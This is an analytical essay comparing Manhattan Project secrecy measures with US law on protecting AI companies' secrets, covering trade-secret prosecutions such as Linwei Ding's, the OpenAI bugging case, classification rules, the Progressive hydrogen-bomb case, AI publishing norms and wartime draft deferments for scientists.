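### One engineer, three recipients

The table gives the maximum punishment, in each set of circumstances, for an engineer who writes down an unpublished method for training a model and passes the description on. The 1943 equivalent is an engineer who describes a way of separating uranium.

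| Recipient | Manhattan Project, 1943 | Unclassified company secret today | Classified contract today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign government | Espionage Act: 30 years or death | Section 1831: 15 years | Section 794: life, or death in a few cases |
| Domestic rival | Espionage Act: 10 years for a document, probably nothing for a conversation | Section 1832: 10 years, plus a civil suit | Section 793: 10 years, plus section 1832 if it is also a trade secret |
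| The public | As for a rival, but 30 years or death if the engineer meant it to reach the enemy | Civil suit and dismissal; section 1832 only with proof of intended economic benefit | Section 793: 10 years |

An engineer who posts an ordinary company's secret method online out of principle, with no wish to enrich anyone, may commit no federal crime. A prosecutor could argue that every rival benefits, but would have to prove that the engineer intended that benefit. Computer-crime law probably doesn't apply either, because the Supreme Court held in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) that people don't exceed their authorised access by misusing files they were allowed to open. The company can sue the engineer for disclosing its secret, but by then its competitors will have read the method, and few engineers could pay for the loss.

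Under a classified contract, the same post is a serious crime, and the engineer can't defend it by arguing that the public deserved to know. But the contract doesn't cover the company's ordinary commercial research. If the engineer takes a method from that research, the middle column applies, even if another team at the company works for the Pentagon.

The Act covered disclosures to allied governments too, so a scientist who gave the Soviet Union bomb secrets in 1943 because he thought it deserved them could still face the death penalty, even though it was an American ally. Today, federal law also makes it a crime to act in the United States under a foreign government's direction without notifying the Attorney General, whether or not the information involved is a trade secret. The maximum sentence is ten years. Prosecutors used this charge against Ahmad Abouammo, a Twitter employee who helped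 Saudi Arabia obtain confidential information about the platform's users. The US Department of Justice's *Former Twitter Employee Sentenced To 42 Months In Federal Prison* gives his original sentence, and its *United States v. Ahmad Abouammo* lists a re-sentencing hearing for June 2025.

### Linwei Ding

Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen and permanent resident of the United States, joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. He copied confidential files to a personal account from May 2022 to May 2023, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* The files described Google's AI chips, its networking hardware and the software that joins thousands of chips into a supercomputer for training models. ABC News' *Ex-Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets* reported in 2024 that, according to prosecutors, a Chinese start-up offered him a job as chief technology officer within weeks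 of the first upload, at about $14,800 a month. He founded a company in China in 2023. In a document he circulated that November, he proposed to replicate and upgrade Google's computing platform, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. While he was in China promoting the company, an intern used his badge at Google to make it look as if he was in the office.

Google investigated and referred the case to the authorities, who arrested him in March 2024. The first indictment had four counts of trade-secret theft, but he went to trial on seven counts under section 1832 and seven under section 1831. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted him on all fourteen. The defence had unsuccessfully argued that many Google employees and contractors could see much of the material, according to Infobae's *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales* (2026).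 That argument is still a risk for any company that lets most of its engineers read a shared code repository, as OpenAI reportedly did, because a future defendant can use that openness to dispute whether the company took reasonable measures to protect its secrets.

On 20 August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the seven section 1831 convictions (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). He wrote that the evidence couldn't show beyond reasonable doubt that Ding, while he was copying files, knew or intended that the Chinese government would benefit. The strongest evidence in press accounts of a link to the Chinese state is Ding's application to a government-backed talent programme towards the end of 2023, months after the uploads stopped. A thief who steals first and looks for a state sponsor afterwards can therefore escape section 1831, and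 a careful thief could deliberately act in that order.

Chhabria sentenced Ding on 1 September 2026 for the seven trade-secret counts. Each carried up to ten years in prison, but he gave Ding 12 months less a day, followed by two years of supervised release. Business Today's *Ex Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology* also reports a $25,000 fine and more than $189,000 in restitution. The sentencing guidelines had recommended zero to six months, which Chhabria considered too little for what he called a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property". Ding's lawyers had asked for three months of home confinement. The recommendation was probably low because the guidelines tie punishment for theft largely to the victim's financial loss. Google still had its files, and the defence said nobody had shown that Ding sold anything.

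This is weak deterrence by the Army's standards, and a year in prison is a small risk compared with the $100 million offer that Aschenbrenner imagined. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reported in October that Ding is appealing, so the sentence may change. The State Department had meanwhile sanctioned his business network, which Hess (2026), in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*, counts as five Chinese entities. The government could do that without proving to a jury what Ding knew in 2022.

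### The recorder at OpenAI

At the end of September 2026, OpenAI found a recorder hidden behind a television in an executive conference room. The device, a circuit board and microphone about the size of a thumb, was wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the television's USB port. The company examined it and reported one of its engineers, Abdulrahman Alfozan, to the FBI, according to Hindustan Times' *‘No spy story’*. Agents arrested him on 9 October, three days before he and his family were due to fly to Saudi Arabia on one-way tickets, and OpenAI dismissed him the same day. He is a Saudi citizen and a permanent US resident.

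The US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) announced that Alfozan was charged under federal wiretap law with intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison and a $250,000 fine. The charge makes sense for a quick arrest because prosecutors have to prove that he secretly recorded conversations or tried to, which is much easier than proving that what he heard was a trade secret or that a foreign government would benefit. But the law punishes eavesdropping, so the maximum penalty is the same whether the recorder picked up a training method or gossip. An executive who attended the same meetings and told a rival what was said would not have broken this law.

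Officials have described the case in much graver terms than the charge. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, linked it to winning a global race for superintelligence, and the US attorney in San Francisco called it a matter of national security. In court, the government called Alfozan a danger to national security because of the allegations and his Saudi connections. Metz and Mekelburg report in *OpenAI staffer accused of planting recording device in office denied bail* that prosecutors said he had been in frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family who was recruiting him for an AI project. His lawyers said he was close to becoming an American citizen and that suspicious electronics in his home monitored heating, water and the cat's litter box. The magistrate judge, Alex Tse, refused bail on 19 October, troubled by a Saudi consulate's offer to pay any bond he set.

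Alfozan pleaded not guilty on 6 November, according to ITHome's *OpenAI 窃听案进入抗辩阶段*, a Chinese report based on *The Wall Street Journal*. Later that month prosecutors told the court they knew of no evidence that he had committed espionage, stolen trade secrets or acted for a foreign government. On 24 November Tse ordered his release on a $1 million bond with an ankle monitor and a curfew. Tse said that the case as it stood involved "no spy story", according to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*. At that hearing a prosecutor said that investigators had found 540 recordings on one device, dozens of them of OpenAI meetings, and trade-secret material on Alfozan's computer. This is consistent with prosecutors knowing of no evidence of theft, because an engineer may have such material for his job.

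In December prosecutors asked a judge to return him to custody, citing his ties to Saudi Arabia (KQED, *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy*). His trial is due to start on 20 January 2027, though the defence plans to ask for a delay (Constantin, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial*). Prosecutors could still add charges, as they did with Ding. The wiretap charge is their strongest, based on what they have shown so far.

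### What a confidentiality agreement can't forbid

The law limits the secrecy that companies can impose on their staff. Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act, people are immune from criminal and civil liability under trade-secret law if they disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. An employee could give a regulator the full description of a training method on those terms. Employers must mention the immunity in their confidentiality agreements, or they lose the right to claim extra damages and legal fees from an employee who wasn't told.

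The immunity covers suspected violations of law, and much of what worries AI researchers is legal. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), told senators in April 2026 that existing whistleblower laws leave AI workers largely unprotected for this reason, and she supported a bill from Senator Chuck Grassley to protect them (*Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, 2026). She also argued that their disclosures would rarely threaten trade secrets, because the public mostly needs to know about test results, risk assessments and how far companies have automated their own research. She is mostly right, although a detailed account of automated research might show a rival which methods work.

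California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, bars frontier AI developers from using contracts or retaliation to stop certain employees from reporting a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, even if nobody has broken a law. A catastrophic risk is roughly one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The law covers only employees whose job involves assessing or managing critical safety incidents. They can report to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company, but SB 53 does not protect them if they go to a newspaper.

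Companies have also tried to silence people in ways they could not easily defend in public. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign lifelong agreements not to criticise it, and that those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. The agreements also barred employees from mentioning that they existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused to sign even though he expected to lose most of his family's wealth. Sam Altman apologised and said the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity. Within days OpenAI told former employees that it wouldn't do so and released most of them from the agreement not to criticise it.

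OpenAI dropped the terms without losing a lawsuit, mainly because they embarrassed it in front of the people it wanted to keep and hire. Loss of equity was the strongest penalty it had, in some cases larger than any fine a court was likely to impose. The Army had less reason to worry that its warnings would put off recruits, since people expected severe rules in a war and Congress had set the penalties.

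### Could model weights be national defense information?

If model weights were national defense information, the Espionage Act would protect them without classification and largely fill the empty space in the table for an engineer who publishes out of principle. Some of the law supports that reading. *Gorin* extends the Act to "national preparedness", and officials already describe frontier AI in those terms. Toner told a House subcommittee in May 2025, in testimony published by CSET, that the government has a critical national security interest in protecting AI companies' trade secrets. The Act's lower standard of proof would matter too. Prosecutors who couldn't prove that Ding knew he was helping the Chinese government might have found it easier to prove that he had reason to believe his copying would give a foreign nation an advantage.

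The objections are stronger for an ordinary commercial model. Hand's reasoning in *Heine* concerned what the armed services had withheld, and the *Rosen* judge wanted proof that the government held the information closely. A company that locks up its weights for commercial reasons satisfies neither test. Section 793 also depends on who is entitled to receive the information. Government rules determine who may receive classified papers, but for unclassified weights the only guide would be the company's own access list, so a private employer would in effect decide who commits a federal crime. It would also be hard to explain why other companies can publish their weights for anyone to download. Congress would have had little reason to pass a separate law for commercial secrets in 1996, with lower penalties for helping a foreign state, if the Espionage Act already covered them.

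Prosecutors seem to see the difficulty, since they charged neither Ding nor Alfozan under the Espionage Act, although officials in both cases described the technology as vital to the country. Neither man has been charged with stealing model weights, so the cases don't settle the question. The argument would be much stronger if a company had built the model for the military, or if the Defense Department had asked the company to keep the weights out of foreign hands. Such a request would largely answer Hand, but unless the government classified the weights, a jury would still have to decide who was entitled to see them.

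## Classification and control of publication

If an official classified a company's model weights, a jury would no longer have to work out who was entitled to see them. The company can't classify them itself. It can forbid its staff to publish, but it can't bind an outsider who independently develops the same method or finds a copy of it. The government has been able to bind such outsiders over nuclear information since 1946. During the war it relied more on asking people not to publish, as did the physicists who kept fission research out of the journals before the Army became involved.

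### Physicists who held back their papers

In February 1939, about two months after chemists in Berlin first split the uranium nucleus, Leo Szilard began asking physicists in the United States, Britain and France to hold back their results. He and his allies proposed that physicists still submit their papers to journals, so that the submission date would establish who had made a discovery first, but ask editors to delay printing them (Quist 2002, *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*).

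Most American and British physicists in the field were receptive to the scheme, and the editors of the main journals agreed to it, but it failed in 1939. Some Americans saw no need for it, and Frédéric Joliot, who led the French work, never joined, which Quist attributes to poor communication. That spring Joliot's group published its estimate of how many neutrons each fission releases, and physicists everywhere could see that a chain reaction was likely.

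Szilard's group also raised the matter with the government's uranium committee, which had no interest in controlling information. Admiral Harold Bowen, who attended its meeting on 27 April 1940 as an observer, suggested that the scientists impose any censorship they thought necessary, since the government would do nothing. Some were already doing so. Fermi had agreed to withhold the graphite measurement, and Louis Turner of Princeton kept back a paper on making a new fissionable element, later called plutonium, from ordinary uranium in a reactor, which might have pointed German scientists towards an easier route to a bomb. Shortly afterwards the *Physical Review* printed a Berkeley paper on the discovery of neptunium, which contained a clue to the same idea. British scientists were so annoyed that their embassy made an official protest.

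Gregory Breit, a physicist who knew Szilard, led the National Research Council to set up its committee on publication in the spring of 1940. By early June his subcommittee on uranium was reviewing fission papers before journals printed them. It sent the sensitive ones to a small number of researchers and planned to publish them eventually under their original dates, so that authors kept the credit even though they lost most of their readers for a few years. The system depended on the journals, because in 1940 a paper that no editor would print reached hardly anyone. An AI researcher today can post a paper on a public preprint server without asking an editor.

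The Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American journals had almost stopped publishing articles on the atomic nucleus. He concluded that the United States had made the subject secret, and wrote to Stalin about it.

### Who could mark a wartime paper secret

The scientists who ran the National Defense Research Committee had to persuade the Army and Navy that professors could keep secrets. Quist thinks this is why they adopted strict compartmentalisation. Under the committee's rules of August 1940, whoever produced information gave it a provisional classification, and the committee's secretary made the final decision. The Army later applied its own regulation on military information to the whole Manhattan Project. By November 1945 the Manhattan District had four markings, from Top Secret down to Restricted, which covered even "relatively unimportant technical and operating information".

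Classification markings bound people who had joined the work, through an oath, a contract or enlistment. Physicists outside the project had signed nothing, and the Espionage Act did not yet cover ordinary talk among Americans. Hiring these physicists was the simplest way to make classification apply to them. In February 1942 Vannevar Bush overruled the Navy's objection to Compton in a letter that Wellerstein reproduces. Bush wrote that if a bomb came within reach, the project should bring in nearly every American physicist who knew the subject and keep them all "under thorough control", but that the time for this had not arrived.

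The Army had no power to stop people who had never worked for it from deducing what its secret sites were for. Oppenheimer told a Senate committee in 1945 that he thought every physicist in the country had known a year earlier what Los Alamos was doing, because so many scientists in such a remote place aroused suspicion. He said they didn't talk about it because that would have been against the national interest. Early in 1945, seven visiting Indian scientists asked to tour the uranium plant in Tennessee. Security officers looked for a leak, but the visitors, who resented the treatment, said they had deduced what the plant was for.

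### A request to editors

Roosevelt created the Office of Censorship in December 1941 and put Byron Price, an Associated Press news executive, in charge. Price's staff could legally open letters and cables crossing the border, but they had no legal power over what American newspapers printed. In January 1942 Price issued a code of wartime practices asking editors to leave out information such as troop movements and ship sailings unless an appropriate official had released it. Editors who were unsure could ask the office for a ruling. Those who ignored the code risked little more than a public rebuke, unless the story also violated the Espionage Act.

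The request of 28 June 1943 extended the code to atom smashing, atomic energy and fission, the military use of radioactive materials, equipment such as cyclotrons, and a list of elements. The list was dangerous because thousands of newsrooms would learn from it what the government was worried about. Its drafters therefore put uranium among elements that had no part in the bomb, such as ytterbium.

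Most editors complied, but there were exceptions. In March 1944 the *Cleveland Press* ran a story by the columnist John Raper that described a secret city in New Mexico under Oppenheimer's direction and guessed at what went on there. By some accounts Groves looked into having Raper drafted, but dropped the idea when he learned that Raper was about seventy. The same month *Astounding Science Fiction* printed a story by Cleve Cartmill about a uranium bomb, and counterintelligence agents visited its editor, John W. Campbell. Campbell later said he had persuaded them that readers would notice if atomic stories suddenly vanished from the magazine. Flerov had already drawn a similar inference from the absence of articles in physics journals.

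AI companies can sometimes get similar restraint from people they don't employ. Security researchers who find a flaw in a company's software often agree to wait, commonly about 90 days, before publishing it. As under Breit's system, they keep the credit and know roughly how long they must wait. A reporter who held a story about an unpublished training method would have no assurance of credit and no known end to the wait, since the company has no date on which it would welcome publication.

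### Secrecy orders on patents

Patent law lets the government impose secrecy on private inventors it has not funded. A law of October 1917 let the Commissioner of Patents keep certain private inventions secret in wartime, and Congress widened the power in 1940, before the United States entered the Second World War. The Manhattan Project also filed patent applications on its own inventions so that the government would own the rights, and the Patent Office kept those applications secret.

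The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 made the power permanent. The Patent Office shows the Defense Department, the Energy Department and certain other agencies applications that might matter to national security. If an agency head decides that disclosure would harm national security, the Commissioner must withhold the patent and order the inventor to keep the invention secret. In peacetime an order lasts up to a year, and the agency can renew it any number of times. The inventor can appeal to the Secretary of Commerce and claim compensation for damage the order causes. Anyone who knows of the order and wilfully discloses the invention faces up to two years in prison. In recent years about 6,000 orders have been in force, according to Patent Office figures collected by the Federation of American Scientists.

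In 1978 the government used the Invention Secrecy Act to impose a secrecy order on George Davida, a computer science professor at the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee who had applied for a patent on an encryption device. His university protested publicly, and the government withdrew the order within weeks.

A secrecy order could cover a training method that an AI company tried to patent. An engineer who knew of the order and posted the method online, even out of principle, would commit a federal crime. But the company couldn't count on this protection, because an agency decides whether to issue an order. The company would also have to obey the order, and it would need permission to share the method with a partner or file for a patent abroad.

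The larger difficulty is that a company with a valuable secret has good reason not to apply for a patent. A patent gives its owner a legal monopoly in return for a public description, and the Patent Office normally publishes an application 18 months after filing. If the company relies on trade-secret law instead, no examiner sees its method and no agency gets the chance to order secrecy. The Act therefore applies mostly to methods that their owners were willing to publish.

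### Information that is secret from birth

After the war, Congress decided that the Espionage Act was too weak to protect atomic information. Senator Brien McMahon's first bill, in December 1945, would have left basic scientific findings unrestricted and controlled only the related techniques. Witnesses doubted that anyone could separate the two. One told the senators that science and practical know-how "run into one another in indescribable confusion". News of a Soviet spy ring in Canada then broke in February 1946, and the lawmakers who wanted tighter control prevailed.

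The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a category called Restricted Data. It covered all data on making or using atomic weapons, on producing the fissionable material for them, and on using that material for power, except what the new Atomic Energy Commission decided to release. Unlike ordinary classified information, Restricted Data is secret from the moment it exists, or "born classified", without any decision by an official and no matter who produced it. A physicist who works out a weapon design at home has created Restricted Data, and commits a crime by passing it on with reason to believe that it will injure the United States or help a foreign nation. Quist points out that people could even lose the right to possess information they had produced themselves.

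For decades the commission mostly enforced this by asking. In March 1950 it asked *Scientific American* to cut parts of an article by Hans Bethe on the hydrogen bomb. The magazine deleted several sentences and destroyed 3,000 copies it had already printed. In the 1960s four companies researching gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium, stopped when the commission asked them to. Both the magazine and the companies knew that a statute backed these requests, whereas Price's editors had faced no such statute.

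Officials have since narrowed the rule in practice. Under Energy Department regulations from 1998, privately produced information counts as Restricted Data only if the Secretary of Energy or the deputy decides so personally and in writing. A Secretary first did this in June 2001, for a laser method of separating isotopes. Research on new ways of separating isotopes also stays unclassified until it shows a reasonable potential to produce practical quantities. That threshold would suit AI research better than secrecy from birth, since most training ideas fail or turn out not to matter. But the Act covers nuclear information, so it does not apply to an algorithm for training a chatbot, however valuable the algorithm becomes.

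### Why a company cannot classify

Outside the nuclear field, the power to classify comes from the president. President Obama set the current rules in Executive Order 13526, signed in December 2009 and reproduced in the White House's *21st Century Government*. The order is still in force, according to *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026) by the Information Security Oversight Office, the part of the National Archives that oversees classification. It allows only the president, the vice-president, agency heads and other officials whom the president designates, and people with a written delegation from them to classify information in the first place, and they must be able to describe the damage that disclosure would do.

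Officials with classification authority can classify only information that is "owned by, produced by or for," or under the control of the government. A training method that a company invented with its own money and uses in its own products meets none of these conditions, so neither its chief executive nor the Secretary of Defense could classify it. But if an engineer working under a government contract produces something that seems to need classifying, the engineer must protect it and send it to the right agency, which has 30 days to decide whether to classify it.

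The hard cases depend on the meaning of "control", which Obama's order does not define. An agency that only buys access to a commercial model probably doesn't control its weights, just as the Army doesn't control a truck maker's designs by buying trucks. A contract that let the Defense Department decide who could see the weights would give it a much better argument that it controls them. If a company trained a special version of its model on classified material for the department, the resulting weights would be information produced for the government, and an official could classify them without classifying the original model.

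The classification rules are also poorly suited to protecting a company's lead. Officials may not classify information to restrain competition, or classify basic scientific research that has no clear connection to national security. If there is significant doubt about the need to classify information, it stays unclassified. The order's sanctions, such as suspension or loss of access, apply to government employees, contractors, licensees and grantees. Anyone else who comes across a classified paper risks prosecution under the Espionage Act instead.

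### The hydrogen bomb article

*The Progressive*, a Wisconsin magazine, tested how far the government could go against people who had never agreed to keep a secret. In 1978 it commissioned Howard Morland to write about secrecy in nuclear weapons production. Morland was a freelance writer with an economics degree, a few undergraduate science courses and no clearance. Over six months he pieced together how a hydrogen bomb works from public sources, officially permitted tours of weapons plants and interviews with employees. In February 1979 the magazine sent the article to the Energy Department and asked it to check the technical details.

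Department officials replied that parts of the article were Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite them. The editors refused, and the government sued. In *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979), Judge Robert Warren of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin first tried to send the dispute to a panel of weapons scientists and journalists. When that failed, he issued a preliminary injunction that barred the magazine from disclosing the article's Restricted Data while the case continued but let it print the rest. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.)*, American courts have rarely stopped a publication in this way.

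American courts presume that a prior restraint, an order that stops publication in advance, is unconstitutional. The Supreme Court had refused one in 1971, when the government tried to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Two justices in that case would have accepted a restraint only where publication would surely do direct, immediate and irreparable harm. Warren thought the article met that test. He conceded that nobody builds a hydrogen bomb in a basement, but he found that the article could save a medium-sized country time by offering "a ticket to by-pass blind alleys". He reasoned that wrongly silencing the magazine could be corrected later, whereas wrongly letting it publish might lead to nuclear war.

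Warren interpreted "immediate" very broadly, since any country that read the article would still have needed years and a large industry to build the weapon. He also decided a dispute between experts on written statements alone, without hearing witnesses questioned. Still, his reasoning is the closest a court has come to accepting that speech can be dangerous because it saves a rival time. An unpublished training method is valuable to a rival for the same reason.

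The secrecy rules handicapped the defence. Morland and the editors turned down security clearances because accepting them would have meant signing agreements not to publish. Their lawyers accepted clearances, so they could not tell their clients what they had heard in the closed hearings. The government also confirmed much of Morland's account by suing. A group of scientists at Argonne National Laboratory complained to a senator that official statements in the case had shown that Morland's design was essentially right, which nobody could have learned from unclassified sources.

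A researcher then found detailed weapon reports on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library, where officials had put them by mistake. Warren ruled in June that the error had not made them public and kept the injunction in place. A hobbyist, Chuck Hansen, had worked out a design of his own and described it in a letter to a senator. The government got a court order to stop a student newspaper in Berkeley from printing the letter, but a small Madison paper, the *Press Connection*, printed it on 16 September. This led the Justice Department to drop the case, and the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit dismissed the appeal in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979) on 1 October. Morland's article appeared in the November issue. No higher court ruled on whether Warren was right or whether information can constitutionally be born secret.

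A capable chatbot might now help a user do in an afternoon some of what took Morland six months. Since 2024, Anthropic has worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the Energy Department's weapons agency, to test whether its models give out dangerous nuclear information. An AI company could end up holding Restricted Data on this subject without having asked for it.

### Could the government classify AI research?

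*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) examines a law that would do for AI research roughly what the Atomic Energy Act did for nuclear physics. Agencies could classify certain kinds of research even when private researchers did the work, and anyone who published it would face the same consequences as for publishing other classified information. Mark and Scher favour the idea because they want to keep dangerous methods from malicious actors. But they think a court would treat it as a prior restraint, so the government would have to show that the particular research posed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat.

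Mark and Scher expect the Constitution to protect some parts of AI work more than others. Academic research has the strongest claim and commercial research perhaps a weaker one. Algorithms probably count as speech, because people use them to explain ideas. Weights probably don't, because they are instructions for a machine. The main precedent is a 1990s case in which the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged export rules that required him to get a licence before publishing his encryption program. A district court agreed that the program was speech, but the litigation ended without a binding decision from a higher court. If Mark and Scher are right, the government would find it easier to control the weights, which companies already lock up, than the methods that researchers know.

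The government would find this test hard to meet for most AI papers. In 1979 it could show that Morland had described a hydrogen bomb and that such a bomb could kill many people. A paper on a cheaper way to train a model does harm only if someone with enough computing power uses the method to build a dangerous system and then misuses it or loses control of it. Each of these steps weakens the claim that publication causes direct harm. Warren's opinion helps the government a little, but it is a preliminary ruling by one district judge about the most destructive weapon ever made.

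The constitutional limit matters less where an AI company wants secrecy, because the company would have no reason to sue. Challenges would come from professors, developers who publish their weights, and former employees. The government usually relies on signed agreements to control what its own former employees publish. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court enforced a former CIA officer's promise to submit his writings for review and made him give up his earnings from a book he had published without that review. AI company employees also sign secrecy agreements, but the Justice Department would not sue to enforce them.

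### How AI companies publish

Modern AI research developed with publishing habits close to those Szilard tried to suspend. Researchers post papers as preprints, before peer review, and then present them at conferences. NeurIPS, one of the largest, accepted more than 5,000 papers in 2025. Companies took part fully. In 2017, Google researchers published a conference paper describing the transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, and OpenAI built its GPT models on that design. Some developers go further and release open weights, which anyone can download and run.

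AI companies had good reasons to publish research and release models. Researchers build their reputations on published work, so a company that lets them publish can hire better people. Outsiders find faults in a released model and write software for it without pay. Mark Zuckerberg argued in July 2024 that open models would keep Meta from depending on a competitor's technology, and that Meta could afford to release them because it didn't make its money by selling access to models.

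The leading companies have since stopped describing how they train their best models. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the model's size and a breakdown of its training data. Its March 2023 report on GPT-4 left out the size, hardware, data and training method, citing competition and safety. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told *The Verge* that the company had been wrong to share so much. *The Washington Post* reported that Google's research chief, Jeff Dean, had told staff in February 2023 that the company would hold back papers until it had turned the work into products. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had imposed a six-month embargo on strategically important papers about generative AI. One researcher there said they could not imagine the company releasing the transformer paper now.

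Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index scores developers out of 100 on what they disclose about their models, including data, computing power and use. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, partly because the researchers changed some of the questions and companies between editions, which made the test harder. In 2025, IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Companies disclosed least about what happens after release and about their training data and computing power, which are among the things a rival would most like to know.

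A company can keep a method secret only until someone else publishes something similar. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released the weights of its R1 reasoning model with a paper on how it had trained the model, and *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version that September. OpenAI had released a comparable model months earlier without disclosing its method. Joliot's group had likewise published findings that Szilard was withholding, but DeepSeek, unlike the group, had never been asked to wait and gained attention and users by publishing.

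Staff bear part of the burden of secrecy. A former DeepMind researcher told the *Financial Times* that being unable to publish is a career killer. Breit could promise physicists that their papers would appear later under the original dates. A company could make a similar promise, and a six-month embargo is a step towards one, but the company will be least willing to release methods that still give it an advantage after six months.

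On 6 October 2026, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by a model it has not made public, without describing its methods. Many include proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step of an argument. Mathematicians can therefore judge much of the work without access to the model or knowledge of how OpenAI trained it. OpenAI warned that results without such a check could contain errors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*. Szilard had wanted to withhold results because German physicists could learn what to build from measurements of graphite or neutrons. A rival company learns much less from a proof, though it does learn that a model can produce one.

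## Control over who may leave

A researcher whose employer forbids publication can still take a method to a new job. During the war, the government could discourage many researchers from leaving the bomb project, because a man of military age who left could lose the deferment that kept him out of military service. AI companies have to keep people mainly by paying them, and most of the leading American ones are in California, where an employer can't stop staff from joining a competitor.

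### Asking draft boards for scientists

Under the Selective Training and Service Act of 1940, more than 6,000 local boards, run largely by unpaid volunteers, decided whether each man's job justified deferring him, subject to appeal. The law barred boards from deferring a whole occupation or everyone at a plant, so employers had to make a separate case for each man and show that nobody else could do his work. The Manhattan Project employed thousands of men who could be drafted, many of them in their twenties, and could not tell the boards what they were making.

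Wellerstein (2012), in *The Draft and the Bomb (1942)*, describes an early request to a draft official in Missouri that identified a man as a "cyclotron engineer" at the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, working on one of the most important projects of the government's wartime research agency. He points out that anyone who collected such letters could have worked out which specialists the project needed and where they worked.

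Norman Hilberry, an associate director of the Chicago laboratory, raised a different danger in September 1942. Even his laboratory assistants could see what the problem was and how the scientists were attacking it. If the Army drafted them and the enemy captured one, he wrote, the Axis would learn more about American progress than the Americans knew about the Axis's. He asked whether the project could use this to argue for deferments. The following month Groves wrote a letter that in effect authorised deferments for people on his project. To do so he had to let draft officials know that a large and very secret project existed.

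Wellerstein thinks the problem had gone away by then, but the Manhattan District's personnel history records that it returned in 1943. That spring, draft boards refused deferments to young scientists in key jobs, largely because security rules stopped contractors from explaining what the men did. Groves took up 31 of these cases himself. In October the boards began drafting men who had been fathers since before Pearl Harbor, whom the District had told contractors to hire as a reserve safe from the draft. In December the government ended deferments for men with dependants altogether.

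The District responded by deciding within the project which deferment requests to support. From 1 December 1943, a new office staffed by people who had worked for the draft system screened every request, and a board of three Army officers reviewed the doubtful ones. The office judged each man as a state draft headquarters would have if it had known the secret, then sent the local board a recommendation with as much explanation as security allowed. Draft officials came to trust these recommendations because the District turned down weak cases. In a national survey in June 1945, the District was rated the best of 16 agencies at supporting only deserving cases.

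By the end of 1946 the District had approved 61,219 deferment applications, including renewals. Of these, 14,904 were for men whom the forces had rejected or would take only for limited service. Few of these men were likely to see combat, but from December 1944 a man who left his job without his draft board's consent could face induction even if the Army had previously turned him down. The District's history says it filed for them to control job-changing, absenteeism, idleness and unauthorised strikes. The District refused to support deferment for anyone with a record of changing jobs or striking.

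### Technicians in uniform

When a deferment failed, the Army could draft a man and send him back to the same job. It created the Special Engineer Detachment for this purpose on 22 May 1943, with places for 334 enlisted men. The Manhattan District also searched Army camps, university training programmes and a national register of scientists for soldiers with useful skills. By the time of Hiroshima, it had identified more than 3,500 men with scientific or technical skills, and about half the laboratory staff at Los Alamos belonged to the Detachment.

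The Army could have discharged these men and let contractors hire them as civilians. According to the District, it did not because releasing fit young men in wartime for secret work would have attracted attention and resentment, and because it wanted some specialists to remain under military control for security. It also gave some of the most sensitive clerical jobs to enlisted women because military law bound them. If a uniform would have been conspicuous, the Army moved soldiers into the reserve, where they worked in civilian clothes but were still subject to recall.

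Members of the Detachment often earned less than the civilians beside them, and they could not apply for officer training because of what they knew. Colonel Kenneth Nichols, who ran the District under Groves, recalled that most of those at Oak Ridge felt lucky not to be overseas.

The Army also controlled where soldiers could go after they left the project. It barred them from Europe and from any part of the Pacific where the enemy might capture them, with exceptions for those who had not seen highly classified information. Each man and his commanding officer had to report every change of address until the man died or left the Army. These rules dealt with Hilberry's worry about soldiers, and no private employer can impose anything like them on former staff.

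The Army's power to keep men at Los Alamos did not ensure their loyalty. David Greenglass came there through the Special Engineer Detachment, and Theodore Hall joined it when the Army drafted him. Both gave information to Soviet agents while in uniform.

### Statements of availability

Most of the project's workers built or ran plants, and many were women or men too old for the draft. To keep these workers, the government relied on the War Manpower Commission, which oversaw civilian labour. Under the commission's local plans, employers in essential industries agreed not to hire a worker from another essential employer unless that employer or the federal employment service had issued a "statement of availability" releasing the worker. The project's contractors refused these statements to people they still needed, which in theory kept those people out of other essential jobs for 60 days.

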